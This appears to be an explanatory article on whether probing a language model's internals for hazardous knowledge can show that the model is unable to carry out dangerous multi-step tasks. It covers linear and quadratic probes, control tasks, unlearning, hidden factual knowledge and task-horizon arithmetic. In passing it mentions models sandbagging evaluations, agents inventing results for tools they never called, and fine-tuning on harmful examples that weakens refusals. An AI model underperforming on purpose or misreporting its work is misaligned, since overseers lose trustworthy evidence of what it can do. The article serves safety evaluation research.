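# Hazardous knowledge inside AI models and the ability to carry out dangerous multi-step tasks

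## Probes, fine-tuning and the step from "not found" to "not able"

In AI safety, hazardous knowledge means information that could help someone cause serious harm, such as facts about pathogens or about flaws in widely used software. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pick up some of it because they learn from huge amounts of text. Having this information is different from being able to carry out a dangerous task from beginning to end, including using the necessary tools and correcting mistakes along the way. Researchers test a model's knowledge with quizzes and by searching its internal states, and they test its ability by giving it tasks to carry out.

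Locksmithing offers a harmless example of the difference between knowledge and ability. One model might have learned a locksmithing manual and answer every question about it correctly. Another might control a robot arm and a camera and be able to open a particular lock placed on a bench. Either may fail at the other's task, so someone who hears only that a model "knows about locks" can't tell which of the two they have.

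### Weights, layers and activations

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple processing units arranged in layers, with each layer passing its results to the next. The strength of the connection between two units is called a weight, and training sets these weights. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), whenever the model makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Once training ends, the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

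Activations, by contrast, exist only while the model is processing a text. They are lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer and each position in the text, and different texts produce different lists. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used open models in which each list held between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. Whatever the manual model has retained of its manual is spread across its weights, and nobody can simply read it off. A question about locks brings some of it into the activations, where most searches for knowledge take place.

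### How a concept probe works

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of a text from a model's activations, without changing the model. Tsatsos built one to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, using a typical procedure.

It began with 450 labelled prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe, many of them written to share the same alarming words. One prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and its counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos ran each prompt through the model, recorded the activations at one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens, the words or word fragments that a model takes in one at a time. The next step was to fit a logistic regression, which gives every number in the list its own importance and adds up the result:

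score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations after rescaling, w is the list of weights the probe gives them, b is a fixed offset, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate the probability that an AI agent's whole run is unsafe.

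A probe's score on its training prompts is weak evidence that it works, so researchers then test it on new texts. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt missing from its training set. *Agent Safety From Within* used validation data to choose the layer and scored the final test set only once, so the probe could not be tuned to the test.

A good score doesn't show what a probe has detected. Tsatsos therefore trained a second classifier on only the wording of each prompt and compared the two by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on the prompts with shared alarming words and 0.03 to 0.20 higher on an independent set. On the independent set, the probes also wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly responding to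 how harmful a prompt sounded. A probe for "locksmithing" could likewise respond to the word "key".

Researchers deliberately keep probes simple because, as Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a positive result from a very flexible probe may reflect the probe's own power instead of the model's contents. A large enough network, trained on activations and the right answers, could learn some locksmithing itself. But simplicity also limits what probes can detect. Any family of probes can have directions in activation space that none of its probes respond to, and information along those directions doesn't change their scores.

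### Fine-tuning and agents

Fine-tuning is further training that, unlike probing, changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want and train the model to reproduce them. For the robot arm, these might be recordings of each movement a locksmith makes.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Good attempts earn a reward, and training makes the behaviour behind them more likely. Sometimes a person judges the attempts. In other cases a program checks the result, for example whether a piece of code passes its tests, and developers call these verifiable rewards. Opening a lock suits verifiable rewards well, because the lock either opens or stays shut.

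Imitation requires good examples, usually from a person or a stronger model that can already do the task. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise success, but some attempt has to earn a reward before there is anything to strengthen. An arm that never opens the lock by luck gets no reward, even if it is close to being able to open it. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, treats supervised fine-tuning as the best available way to check that a model lacks an ability. It gives less weight to a failed attempt at reinforcement learning, because that method does not directly encourage intelligent exploration.

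A language model on its own turns text into more text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work over many steps. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result becomes input for the next proposal. Together, the model and scaffold form an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight.

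Scaffolds make it harder to say what knowledge a model has. If a scaffold includes the locksmithing manual, the model can use facts that its weights never stored. A model using a scaffold can also fail in ways that no quiz would catch. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes cases in which a model invents a plausible result for a tool it never called.

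### Why developers want evidence of absence

Evaluators use "dangerous capability" for a model's ability to do something that could lead to serious harm. *Safety Cases* describes the usual test. Evaluators name an unacceptable outcome, identify a strategy that would lead to it, and design a harmless proxy task such that a system unable to do the proxy would also be unable to carry out the strategy. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the term more narrowly, as the ability to help an outside attacker progress along a path to misuse, and they exclude long-running autonomous agents. The term can therefore describe either a model that helps a person or a model that does the work itself. Executable capability, the ability to finish a specified task at a stated success rate, refers only to the model doing the work itself.

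Developers have practical reasons to want proof that a model falls short of a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) builds on those rules and explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing overhead from crossing a threshold at 20% during development, on top of a pause in frontier training.

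If a model is below the capability threshold, its developer can make what safety researchers call an inability argument, which holds that the system "is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to" (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). *Safety Cases* compares this to trusting that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers then relied primarily on such arguments. Developers can no longer use the argument in any domain where a model has since crossed the threshold, but they can still use it for weaker models and for other domains.

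It is hard to show that a model can't do a task. One clear success shows that it can, but a failure could have many causes, such as a clumsy prompt, a poor scaffold, or deliberate underperformance by the model, which researchers call sandbagging. Examining the model's internals might avoid this problem, on the reasoning that no prompt can bring out knowledge the model doesn't have.

In some very simple cases, one can show that a model lacks a capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* points out that anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early text-only model, can conclude that it cannot process audio. This reasoning does not apply to knowledge of pathogens and software exploits, because a text model can learn about both from text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research into how networks compute their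 outputs, still lists as an open question whether such analysis can prove that a model lacks a specific dangerous capability.

### The inference in two steps

Spelled out, the argument from an internal search to a verdict of safety runs as follows:

1. **From "not found" to "not known".** A search of the model's internals turned up no hazardous knowledge, so the model has none.
2. **From "not known" to "not able".** The model has no hazardous knowledge, so it cannot do the dangerous task.

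Both steps appear, in cautious form, in work on unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with a method for removing it. The paper reported that linear probing could not recover the removed knowledge, and it stated that models with low scores on the questions "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) used a linear probe to test whether removal had succeeded, training it on half of the questions and testing it on the other half. Successful removal was expected to leave the probe's accuracy at 0.25, the rate for guessing among four options. The probe read only the model's output scores, so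 its failure tells us little about earlier layers.

The step from "not found" to "not known" is only as reliable as the search. *Representation in large language models* (2025) offers the best argument for it, which is that if every probe researchers try finds nothing, that is strong evidence, though open to revision, that the information is absent. It stays open to revision because, as Mahran (2026) explains in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a probe that gives two different internal states the same reading cannot rule out a difference between them. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* provides direct evidence that some searches ended too soon, reporting that fine-tuning on unrelated material restored a good part of the test score that unlearning had removed in several models. Represented knowledge, meaning information that someone can recover from a model's internal states whether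 or not the model uses it, comes in grades, and a search can miss one grade while ruling out another.

Better searches can fix much of this. But even if a perfect search established that the robot arm's model contained none of the facts in the locksmithing manual, the arm might still be able to open the lock on the bench. The model could have learned the movements through practice, without any of those facts, or its scaffold could supply the manual when needed. Better probing therefore cannot justify the inference from "not known" to "not able", and this problem is the main concern of what follows.

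The step from "not found" to "not able" is sometimes sound. Mahran shows that a model cannot perform a task that requires a distinction it does not draw, though drawing the distinction does not ensure success. For example, a robot arm whose camera image looks the same for a locked and an unlocked door cannot respond differently to the two. Whether the step is sound therefore depends largely on whether the task needs the missing item and whether the model could get it from somewhere other than its weights. Evaluators often assume the answers to these questions. *Safety Cases* considers the threat of terrorists building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, and one of its illustrative proxy tasks is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about the subject. Treating a lower score as proof of inability assumes that nobody could get useful help from a model with that score.

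The manual model is a counterexample to the reverse inference, that a model is dangerous because it has hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues rejected this inference themselves, writing that a model that scores high on their questions is "not necessarily unsafe", because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Jin and colleagues also hold that judging risk by knowledge alone overstates it, but their reason is that a model may know hazardous facts and refuse to share them. Pressure from a determined user can overcome a refusal, but not an inability to put the steps together.

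A medical experiment shows that a model can contain information it fails to use in its answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on patient cases written by physicians, some of them hazardous. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, separated hazardous from benign cases at one layer with an AUC of 98.2%. This means it would rank a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen benign one about 98 times in 100. The model's written answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an AUC summarises the probe's performance across every possible cut-off, while the model's answers reflect a single one. Even so, the model missed more than half of the hazards, although its activations contained enough information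 for a probe to rank the cases well.

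## Represented knowledge

One fact in the locksmithing manual is that a certain lock has five pins. Someone who says that a model "has" this fact could mean any of four things, and each has its own test.

1. *Decodable*: a probe can recover the number from the model's activations. The test is the probe's accuracy on examples missing from its training set.
2. *Used*: the number affects what the model does. The test is to erase or change it inside the model and see whether the output changes.
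3. *Stateable*: the model answers "five" when someone asks. The test is a closed-book question, in several wordings, which the model must answer from its weights.
4. *Usable in a new inference*: the model can combine the number with something else it knows and reach a conclusion that its training text never gave, such as whether this lock has more pins than another. The test is a question about such a conclusion.

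Represented knowledge requires only that the fact can be decoded from the model. The other three require progressively more, but the order isn't strict because a model can use information that a simple probe misses.

### Decodable by whom?

An intercepted message in code contains the enemy's plans, but only for a reader who can break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and define information relative to a class of readers, V:

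I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

In probing, X is the activations, Y is the property of interest, and V might be the set of all linear probes. Each probe assigns a probability to every possible value of Y, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true value. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any probe in V can achieve without the activations as input, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with them. The difference measures how much the activations help probes in V predict Y.

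Suppose half the locks in a test have five pins and half have six. Without the activations, a reader can do no better than give each number a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2). If the best linear probe always gives the right number a probability of 90%, its loss is about 0.15 bits, so the usable information is about 0.85 bits. If no linear probe can beat guessing, the usable information for linear probes is zero, even if another kind of reader could extract the full bit. The formula reduces to mutual information, the standard measure, which ignores how hard the information is to extract, only when V contains every possible function.

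Under the standard measure, processing data can never add information about Y, but it can increase the amount that is usable, as decrypting a message does. The layers of a neural network can do something similar by converting an encoding that a simple probe can't read into one that it can. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations that encode a property in a highly nonlinear way can hold a lot of total information about it but very little that is usable.

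Linear probes can miss information that is present. Lee and Kondor hid two values, a and b, each either −1 or +1, in lists of 64 numbers and tested whether probes could detect if the two were equal. If you plot the four combinations as the corners of a square, the equal pairs sit at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the unequal pairs. Linear probes scored 50.1%, which is chance. Quadratic probes, which can multiply the numbers together, scored 100%, because the product ab is +1 exactly when the values match.

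Real models also encode properties of this kind, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, which depends on both words together. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, a linear probe detected agreement with an AUC of 0.740, while a quadratic probe built around a single product reached 0.930. An unrestricted quadratic probe reached only 0.855 because it was flexible enough to overfit its training data. A larger class of probes can therefore do worse in practice, even though it includes every probe in the smaller class.

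Lee and Kondor also prove that if a family of simple probes has to work equally well after someone rotates, stretches or shifts the activation space, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are degree one and quadratic probes are degree two. For each degree from two to eight, they constructed a task that probes of that degree solved almost perfectly and probes one degree lower could not solve at all. So when a linear probe finds nothing, the natural next step is a quadratic one, and if that also fails, a more complicated representation may still exist.

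### Control tasks

Stronger probes bring back the risk that the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words by part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels instead. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

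| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels. The network probe did nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real labels.

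The random labels are also a clear example of information that can be decoded from a model but that the model does not use. Hewitt and Liang made up the labels after ELMo had been trained, so ELMo could not have used them in its computations, but a linear probe recovered them 71.2% of the time.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe relied on. It does not show that the model lacks the information. Selectivity is also a flawed measure, because the control task assigns random labels by word and activations carry the word's identity. A high score on the control task may therefore reflect how easily a probe can read that identity from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other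 tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own results also fit this explanation. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

Some recent controls target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state came. To rule this out, the control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For hazardous knowledge, the obvious shortcut is alarming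 wording, and Tsatsos's wording-only classifier was a control for it.

### Testing whether a model uses what it represents

In English, the form of a verb depends on whether its subject is singular or plural, as in "the chicken crosses" and "the chickens cross". If a model relies on its representation of grammatical number, switching that representation from plural to singular should change the verb it writes.

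Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, describe how to switch a property represented in a model's activations. Researchers train a probe to detect the property, then adjust the activations until the probe gives the opposite reading, while changing as little else as possible. They pass the altered activations through the model's remaining layers and compare the output with the original. An earlier method, amnesic probing, instead erases the property by removing from the activations everything a linear probe could use to predict it.

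Amnesic probing showed that BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, depends to varying degrees on parts of speech, sentence structure and types of name. When researchers erased a property from BERT's early layers, it often reappeared in later ones, probably because BERT had also encoded it nonlinearly, in a form that a linear method couldn't erase. Properties also reappeared after some nonlinear methods of erasure.

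If the intervention in a causal test changes the model's output, the model was using the property, provided that the intervention didn't damage something else. If the output stays the same, either the model wasn't using the property or the intervention left a copy of it intact.

### Facts that models cannot state

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a model that could complete sentences containing a fact but couldn't answer questions about it. They generated biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained small models on them from scratch. Almost all the details were random. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) points out that using facts that cannot be derived from one another lets researchers separate recall from reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models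 on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

The results depended on how varied the biographies were. When the model trained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, it could predict the first token of each biographical detail with over 99% accuracy. It must have memorized the biographies, since employers were random and couldn't be inferred from the earlier sentences alone. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five differently worded and shuffled biographies per person, it answered 96.6% correctly. A model more than five times larger, trained 1,350 times on one biography per person, did no better than the small model had with one biography.

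The difference came from how the models stored the details. In the single-biography model, a nearly linear probe identified a person's employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to about 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. In the model trained on varied biographies, the probe could read all six details almost perfectly right after the person's name.

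Failing to find knowledge in a model therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it. Probing the single-biography model at a person's name would have found almost nothing, and fine-tuning it to answer questions would have seemed to confirm that the facts were missing. But the facts were in the weights, and the model could produce them when given the opening sentences of the biography. The order of training also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, even a model with single biographies correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others.

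Large commercial models learn from more varied text, but they show a milder version of the same problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two of which were reversed (for example, "Which band played its first gig at this club?" instead of "Where did this band play its first gig?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Because failing one of the four questions was enough for a fact to count as not recalled, the models could state some of these facts when asked in a different way.

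Models that struggled to answer reversed questions could still pick the right answer from several options as well as they could for ordinary questions. A model may therefore answer correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, such as the one Li and colleagues built, without being able to produce the same facts unaided.

Letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why reasoning helps even with simple questions. Generating extra text lets the model do more computation, regardless of the text's content, and recalling related facts can help it recall the right one. But if the model makes up some of those related facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

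### Hidden factual knowledge

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest measurements of the gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what the model states. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers to every question, and another language model judged which were correct. If none were, the researchers added the correct answer.

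They then measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher. "External" scores came from the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call an answer true when asked. The "internal" score came from a linear probe on the model's activations, trained on a separate set of questions.

In all 12 combinations of model and topic, the internal score ranked answers better than any external score. The relative gap averaged 40%, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked both correct answers above every wrong one.

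For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only answers to which the model gave a probability below 1%. This is a problem for evaluators who conclude from repeated failure that a model lacks knowledge. It also limits what sampling can extract from the model. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 generated raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, whereas adding the missing correct answers to the list would have raised it to 32.0%.

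The study covers only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and one wording of each question. A single labelling error can change whether a model appears to know an answer perfectly. The study also does not intervene on the activations, so it doesn't show whether the models use the hidden knowledge for anything else.

### Facts that models can state but not reason with

In *Part 3.2* of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested what else a model could do with the facts it had stored. Their models could give everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy. But when asked whether a person was born in an even-numbered month, the models failed on people outside the fine-tuning set, even after 25,000 training examples. They succeeded if they had learned to write down the month first. When asked which of two people had the higher-ranked detail, out of 100 possible options, they did barely better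 than chance after 2.5 million examples. They could almost never name a person from their details unless the training text had put the details before the name.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 had similar weaknesses in May 2024. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which removes much of the difficulty with even and odd months. So whether a model can use a fact in a new inference depends partly on whether the test allows written reasoning. An evaluator who forbids it will underestimate what the model can do in ordinary use.

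### Hazardous concepts behind a refusal

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which changes what they say more directly than what they represent. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models that refused equally often but had been trained differently, using three sizes of the open model family Qwen1.5. One model in each pair received only safety training. The other was first trained on 1,000 examples of compliance with harmful requests, then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test.

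To examine what a model represents internally when it refuses, the researchers used a method that estimates how one layer's activations would affect the final output and turns the result into a ranked list of words. They took the top 20 words at several layers and at four points in each answer. Another language model then counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. In one case, "phishing" appeared in 5 of 72 lists while the model was refusing the request.

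The models with a harmful past averaged only 0.07 to 0.11 more of these words per list of 20. They had fewer in 3 of the 24 combinations of model size and type of hazard, including cyber abuse in the largest model. With a simpler method of translating activations into words, the difference disappeared in the smallest model.

The two histories also led to different behaviour later. After 200 new harmful examples, the 4-billion-parameter model with a harmful past complied with 44.8% of harmful requests, compared with 32.9% for its counterpart. After 1,000 examples, both complied with about 41%.

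These results show that two models with matching refusal rates can differ in what is decodable from them. They don't show that either model could carry out anything harmful, because the method reads single words and not procedures, and nobody erased the concepts to test whether the models used them. The earlier harmful examples may have taught the models new content or just made familiar associations come up more readily, and the experiment can't separate the two.

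### If only a powerful reader can find the fact

Suppose linear and quadratic probes cannot recover the number of pins in the lock from the model's activations, but a large neural network can. Does the model represent the fact that the lock has five pins?

That depends first on where the answer came from, since a large network that had learned the manual could pick out the name of the lock and supply the number itself. To rule this out, researchers can test the network on facts it has never seen and couldn't work out. Allen-Zhu and Li's imaginary people suit this test because their employers are random, so a network trained on half of the people can't infer where the rest work. If it names their employers correctly, the information must have come from the model, however complicated the network is.

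Once a reader passes that test, the answer should be yes. In Lee and Kondor's equality task, a linear probe recovers none of the information, but a single multiplication recovers all of it, so it would be odd to call the information absent. The model's later layers are nonlinear too, so they may be able to read what a linear probe cannot. Other information would take more computing power to extract than anyone has. It is present mathematically, but its usable information is zero for every real reader, including the model.

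Anyone who claims that a model represents something should therefore specify which readers they mean, and the right choice depends on the claim. A weak reader is best for showing that a fact is present. To argue that hazardous knowledge is absent, evaluators need readers at least as strong as the model's remaining layers and anyone who might try to extract the knowledge. Even a very strong reader has access only to the activations that a particular text produces, so it can miss knowledge that a different text would reveal, as happened in the single-biography model when the text stopped at the person's name.

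## Executable capability

Executable capability is the ability to finish a specified task at a stated success rate, with stated tools, time and attempts. If a claim that a model "can" or "cannot" do something leaves any of these out, two evaluators can test the same model and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

Suppose the robot arm opens a five-pin lock on a bench 60% of the time when it has a set of picks, a camera, ten minutes and one attempt. The table uses invented figures to show how the conclusion changes with the conditions.

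| What changes | Chance of success | Success rate required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% | Able |
| Task: the lock is on a door instead of a bench | 35% | 50% | Not able |
| Tools: no camera | 5% | 50% | Not able |
| Budget: two minutes instead of ten | 20% | 50% | Not able |
| Required success rate: 90% | 60% | 90% | Not able |
| Attempts: three, with 90% still required | 94% | 90% | Able |

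The arm fails all three attempts with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so it succeeds at least once about 94% of the time. This assumes the attempts are independent and a failed attempt doesn't jam the lock.

Evaluators need to test dangerous tasks under the conditions a malicious user would face. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. That may be enough for someone who can keep trying unnoticed, but the same model is of little use to someone with materials for a single attempt.

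Real agents' success also varies widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents performed in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

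Tools are important enough that some definitions of an agent include them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the paper's term for a scaffold. An executable capability therefore belongs to the model and scaffold together, and a model that fails with one scaffold might succeed with a better one.

### Knowledge, planning, execution and repair

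*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) divides what a task requires into knowledge, planning and execution. Knowledge is information about the kinds of step involved and how to combine them. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution is carrying them out. In the paper's example, an agent booking a flight has to know how to read a baggage allowance, plan to check times, baggage and reviews before comparing prices, and then carry out that plan for every flight on the list.

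Most long tasks also require the agent to notice and repair its mistakes. For example, a robotic arm picking a lock has to detect when a pin slips and set it again, as a locksmith would. If it can't detect the slip, it will continue through the remaining steps of a correct plan and fail to open the lock.

An agent can be strong in one of knowledge, planning, execution or error repair and weak in another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, observed that agents of the time seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. A search for hazardous facts inside a model covers only knowledge, so it would have missed those agents' main limitation, and it would also miss any later improvement in planning, execution or error repair.

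### Step accuracy and horizon length

Step accuracy, written p, is the probability that a model performs one step of a task correctly. If p is the same at every step and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of getting through H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. To find how long a task the model can complete with probability s, Sinha and colleagues set the two equal and solve for H:

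p^H = s

H × ln(p) = ln(s)

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

H, rounded up to a whole number, is the horizon length, the number of steps at which the model's chance of having made no mistake falls below s. With s at 50%, a step accuracy of 0.90 gives a horizon of about 7 steps, 0.99 gives 69 and 0.999 gives 693. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. For example, at a step accuracy of 0.99, raising s from 50% to 80% reduces it from 69 steps to 23.

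When step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 90% to 90.5% adds less than one step to the horizon, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds about 69. A single-step quiz would show the same half-point gain in both cases, which is why Sinha and colleagues warn that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. An evaluator who tracks a model's hazardous abilities with short questions could miss a doubling in the length of task it can finish.

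The formula is intended only as an illustration. It assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects itself.

If accuracy falls during a task, the formula gives too long a horizon. A model that is 99% accurate for 20 steps and 95% accurate afterwards drops below a 50% chance of success at step 30 instead of step 69. If errors cluster in certain tasks, the formula can give too short a horizon. For example, a model might make no errors on half of its tasks and have a step accuracy of 98% on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 99%, but its overall success rate never falls below 50%, however long the tasks become, because it always completes the tasks in the first half.

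Self-correction can greatly lengthen the horizon. If a model with a step accuracy of 99% catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, it has an effective step accuracy of 99.9%, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. This works only when mistakes can be undone, which is not the case when, for example, a robot arm snaps a pick inside a lock.

### Testing execution alone

When a model fails at a long task, it's usually hard to tell whether it lacked knowledge, planned badly or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that rules out the first two explanations. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Then they gave it one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

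The dictionary contained all the knowledge the task needed, and the sequence of words served as the plan. The numbers were random and changed with each run, so the model could not have stored them in its weights. A probe for them before the task began would have found nothing, and that result would not have predicted how the model performed.

The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, ranging from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having every total correct so far.

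A constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would give a horizon of 15 steps. Qwen3-32B began close to 100%, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way, and measurements of individual turns confirmed this. Larger models kept going longer than smaller ones even though the smaller ones were given the same information, so size helped with something other than storing facts.

When tested separately on looking up words and adding pairs of numbers, models did both almost perfectly over many turns. When the researchers supplied each number directly and asked only for a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when the model also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing something else. A model could pass a separate test of every operation in this task and still fail the task.

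### Errors that lead to more errors

The decline had two plausible causes. Models can become less accurate as the text they are processing gets longer, whatever it contains. Or a model's earlier mistakes could make later ones more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

To separate the effect of the conversation's length from that of the model's earlier errors, the researchers replaced its previous answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these answers would be wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. When none were wrong, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. If accuracy fell further as they added errors at the same length, the errors were responsible.

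Both effects were real. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the record contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models overcame only the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but they still got worse when the record contained mistakes.

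These models got worse as they repeated a task, whereas people usually improve with practice. This breaks the formula's assumption that errors are independent. A likely explanation for the decline is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a string of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when the researchers turned on "thinking" mode, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning writes out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for success may have weakened the models' tendency to continue the text. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn was closer to a fresh start. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor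 contributed, though the reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

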